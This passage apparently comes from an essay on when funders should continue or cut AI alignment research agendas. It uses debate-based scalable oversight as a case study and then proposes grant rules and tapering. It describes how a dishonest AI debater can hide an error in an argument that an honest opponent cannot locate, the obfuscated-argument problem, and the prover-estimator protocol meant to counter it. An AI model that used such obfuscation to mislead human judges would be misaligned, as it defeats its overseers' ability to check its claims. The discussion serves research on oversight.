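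In a simplified example, both debaters know that a very large number is not prime, but neither can factor it. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor smaller than some value X and none larger than X, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. The judge sees an argument that looks sound and an opponent who can't name a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work only for arguments small or robust enough to check in other ways. They thought theory or machine learning experiments would be better next steps than more debates between people.

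The first theoretical answer came in 2024 and avoided the problem at a high price. The debater had to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which gave up much of the efficiency that had made debate attractive. The 2025 paper keeps the efficiency by giving the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator doesn't look for the error. It only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
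3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge it.

If the prover has hidden an error that nobody can locate, the estimator can give low probabilities throughout, and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can do this with not much more computing power than the prover uses. But the method also rejects correct arguments that would collapse if the probabilities of their parts changed slightly.

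The first version of that proof defined this sensitivity in terms of the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who had not worked on the original found and corrected the error, and the version dated July 2026, about a year after the first, lists all three as authors. Checks like this are the equivalent of replication in theoretical work, and a funder could pay for them before it builds a larger programme on a theorem.

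*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, and the other points to a single step as wrong. The judge then needs only enough information to find and check that step, which is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a calculation with *s* steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't address obfuscation.

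Whether debate can make a real model safer is still unknown. Experiments with language models as judges have shown some gains on standard datasets. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* expects a fair test to need much more human effort and computing power, so the question is hard to answer cheaply. At least one other group, described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, has made human-moderated debate between AIs its main agenda.

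### What a stopping rule would have done

Imagine a funder in 2018 that wrote down when it would stop paying for debate.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stop if human judges can't reliably identify the honest side | Ends all support in 2020 |
| Stop if a serious flaw has no fix after two years | Ends all support in 2022, two years before the first partial fix |
| Stop the experiments with people, but keep a few theorists for five years | Continues at low cost until the 2025 result |

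The first two rules would have ended the research too early if the later theory turns out to be useful, though both sound responsible. The third is close to what Barnes and Christiano recommended, and would have cost only $4.5 million for three theorists at $300,000 a year each over five years. If a fix were worth as much as $50 million of ordinary alignment research, a 9% chance of finding one would have justified the expense.

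Debate is a favourable case, because an agenda that was funded for years after a similar setback and produced nothing would have left fewer papers to discuss. If funders had required sparse autoencoders to beat a linear probe on a practical task, they would have moved money sooner, and probably correctly. The two cases differ in what researchers knew after the setback. Barnes and Christiano could state the obstacle precisely enough for a mathematician to recognise a solution, and hardly anyone had yet tried to find one. Several teams had already looked for practical uses of sparse autoencoders and found few. After a setback, a funder can ask for a precise statement of the obstacle and a list of serious attempts to overcome it.

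### A procedure for moving money

**Conditions for changing a grant.** Before paying, the funder should state what would lead it to give more, the same or less, after checking that these conditions could change its decision. Agenda C will have $8 million in total and agenda B $34 million. With β at 0.5, the last dollar in C does more good than the last dollar in B as long as C's estimate stays above 0.58. Even if C's first two results both scored zero, its estimate would fall only to 0.67. A rule that cut C after two failures would therefore be a mistake, and hiring is more useful to watch.

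| | More | The same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda B | The next four independent results average 8 out of 10 or better, and teams have filled nearly all their new posts | Anything in between | The next four results average below 3.5, or half the new posts are still empty after a year |
| Agenda C | Teams have filled their posts and can name others they would hire | Teams have filled most posts, whatever the first two results | The first three independent results all score zero, or most posts are still empty after a year |

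Below 3.5, B's estimate would fall under 1.03, and the last dollar would be better spent on A. At 8 or better, the estimate would rise to at least 1.33, which would justify giving B about a quarter more next year. The funder pays B $12 million now and holds the other $12 million until the teams have hired. It promises C's $6 million in full because a smaller first payment might not be enough for C to start.

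**The review date should depend on how long results take.** For experiments on existing models, 18 months gives another team time to try to replicate the results. Theory may need four or five years, as work on debate did. Earlier reviews should cover only hiring, spending and whether the team reports its failures. A funder that expects powerful AI within three years can't wait for most theory to mature and would learn too little from reviewing the results early, so it has to rely on its prior and on reviewers.

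Tapering a grant is better than ending it abruptly. A team on $2 million a year might get $1 million in the first year after a decision to stop and $500,000 in the second. That $1.5 million would pay for the team to publish its data and failed experiments, and give its members time to join other agendas. The pension plans' record suggests that decisions to stop are often wrong, and tapering lets the funder reverse one while there is still a team to support.

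**The funder should check whether the project failed or the agenda did.** If a project fails because of a bug, a departed leader or a badly chosen model, the funder should count that as one poor result at most. A new result of zero would lower B's estimate from 1.20 to 1.07, which is still ahead of C's. An agenda fails when the problem would affect every team that shares the method. If B's four earlier results all relied on an assumption that turned out to be false, the funder would have to discard them too, and B's estimate would fall to 1.00 or lower. To tell which has happened, the funder can ask researchers on B's other teams, before they see its decision, whether the same problem would have affected their own work.
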